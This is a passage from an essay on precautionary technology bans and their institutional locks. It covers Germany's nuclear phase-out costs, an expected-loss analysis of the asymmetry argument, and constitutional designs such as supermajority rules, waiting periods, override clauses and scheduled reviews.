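The estimate's most disputable assumption is that Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power if it had kept the reactors. Defenders of the phase-out say that a country with cheap nuclear power would have built fewer wind farms, so some of the coal would have been burned anyway. The objection has some force, but the government's 2010 energy plan, which extended the reactors' lives, had already set a target of 35 percent renewable electricity by 2020, and the government kept that target after Fukushima. Valuing the years of life lost instead of counting every death equally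 would also lower the total, since air pollution mostly kills older people.

Closing the reactors did reduce the risk of an accident. Suppose an accident would cost $200 billion, roughly what the Japanese government expected to spend on Fukushima. To justify a phase-out costing $12 billion a year, the ten closed reactors would have needed a 6 percent chance of such an accident every year. The world has had two releases on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 18,000 reactor-years, which suggests a chance of about 0.1 percent a year for ten reactors. The conclusion is less secure under assumptions more favorable to the phase-out. If an accident in densely populated Germany cost ten times as much, and the phase-out cost only as much as the lowest estimate, a chance of about 0.2 percent a year would be enough to justify it.

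The phase-out was an ordinary statute, so no lock caused these costs, but they show how high the costs could be if a lock protected a limit like this one.

### The asymmetry argument

The usual defence of strict early limits is that a society can later lift a ban on a safe technology, but may get no second chance after permitting a catastrophic one. So a ban may be the better choice even if the technology is probably safe.

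Suppose a technology has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 units. If the technology is safe, we lose 2 units of benefits for each year we go without it.

| Decision | Loss if dangerous (5%) | Loss if safe (95%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow now | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Ban for 10 years, then decide correctly | 0 | 20 | 19 |
| Ban for 50 years, then decide correctly | 0 | 100 | 95 |

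The ten-year ban is the best choice, although it will turn out to be needless 19 times out of 20. The fifty-year ban is worse than no ban at all. With the other numbers unchanged, the argument fails if any of the following holds:

- the chance of catastrophe is below about 2 percent
- the catastrophe would cost less than 380
- the lost benefits exceed about 5.3 a year
- the ban lasts longer than about 26 years

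A ban can also fail because people know no more about the risk when it ends after ten years. They then allow the technology and run the same risk, having also lost ten years of benefits. A ban that also stops the research needed to assess the risk may fail this way. The ban is worth having only if there is at least a 38 percent chance that the decade reveals the truth about the risk. The same threshold applies if the ban prevents only part of the danger because somebody abroad builds the technology anyway.

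Even a reversible policy can do permanent harm. Germany could repeal its nuclear phase-out, but that would not bring back anyone who had died from coal smoke. A ban on a medical technology would also cause deaths that repeal could not undo. These deaths should count fully as lost benefits, but they are easy to leave out because nobody can identify the victims.

The argument becomes unreliable when the possible catastrophe is very large. If the loss is a million instead of 1,000, a 1 in 50,000 chance is enough to justify the ten-year ban. Nobody can estimate the dangers of a new technology that precisely, so anyone who can imagine a bad enough outcome could get anything banned. Sometimes the banned technology would have prevented a disaster, as supporters of smallpox research say about drugs tested on the live virus. The asymmetry is most useful when the mechanism of harm is known and there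 is some way to learn more.

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, uses similar reasoning to answer Waldron. Criminal courts acquit some guilty people because convicting the innocent is worse. If wrongly allowing a violation of rights is likewise worse than wrongly blocking a law, then courts and legislatures should each be able to stop a law that might violate rights. This argument doesn't assume that judges are wiser than legislators. However, two vetoes also block more harmless laws. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer describes the choice about constraints in general as weighing the expected harm from letting bad officials decide badly against the expected harm from stopping good officials from deciding well.

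### Keeping a limit firm and correctable

An institution can combine firmness and correction by making restrictions easier to tighten than to loosen. The Romanian and Hungarian constitutions, as Elster describes them, let legislators change certain rights only by extending them. A technology law could likewise let a simple majority add restrictions and require two-thirds to remove them. Over time, though, the law would move towards the strictest version any majority had ever wanted, even if that majority lasted only a month and acted out of fear. Legislators who wanted to try a stricter rule for two years would also hesitate, because they might never be able to remove it. Letting new restrictions expire unless two-thirds confirm them would fix these problems, but some good restrictions would be lost.

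Waiting periods suit passing temptations, and Waldron accepts them. In Norway, one parliament proposes a constitutional amendment and the next decides, so voters get a say in between. Sweden requires two successive parliaments to pass the same change. Every vote counts equally, but a majority that lasts long enough always wins, and a pressure such as commercial rivalry can easily outlast an election. Waiting periods also delay urgent corrections. In the example above, a four-year wait to lift a needless ban means a loss of 8. Firms that expect the repeal will also start investing during the wait, like the house builders on the flood plain.

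A duty to explain constrains the majority even less. Canada's Charter of Rights lets a legislature override some rights if it says so expressly in the statute, and the override expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. The drafters expected legislatures to find this embarrassing. Quebec, which had not agreed to the new constitution, responded in 1982 by adding the same sentence to all its laws, and the Supreme Court of Canada later held that a bare declaration was enough. Unless a duty to explain specifies who judges the explanation, a government can meet it by copying out a paragraph. If a court is the judge, Waldron's complaint about lawyers arguing over texts applies again.

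A limit can be reviewed on a fixed schedule and stay in force unless it is changed, rather than expire on schedule as Jefferson wanted. Under Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776, voters elected a Council of Censors every seven years, which could call a convention to amend the constitution. Poland's constitution of 1791 planned a special review every 25 years but lasted only two years. New York asks its voters every twenty years whether to hold a convention, and if they vote no, as 83 percent did in 2017, the state constitution stays in force. Keeping the old rules as the default avoids the gap that Madison feared, when the old law has lapsed and nobody can agree on a new one. But it gives up most of what Jefferson wanted, because earlier generations' rules still stand whenever people are divided or uninterested. Scheduled reviews also give lobbyists a date to prepare for.

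The lock could also weaken on a schedule. A law might require a two-thirds vote to lift a ban for its first twenty years and a simple majority afterwards. The stronger lock would protect the ban while the danger is least understood, and would end before the 26-year mark, at which the ban in the example does more harm than it prevents. The weakness is that memories of the original scare will have faded by then, so people will have to defend any limit that is still worth keeping.
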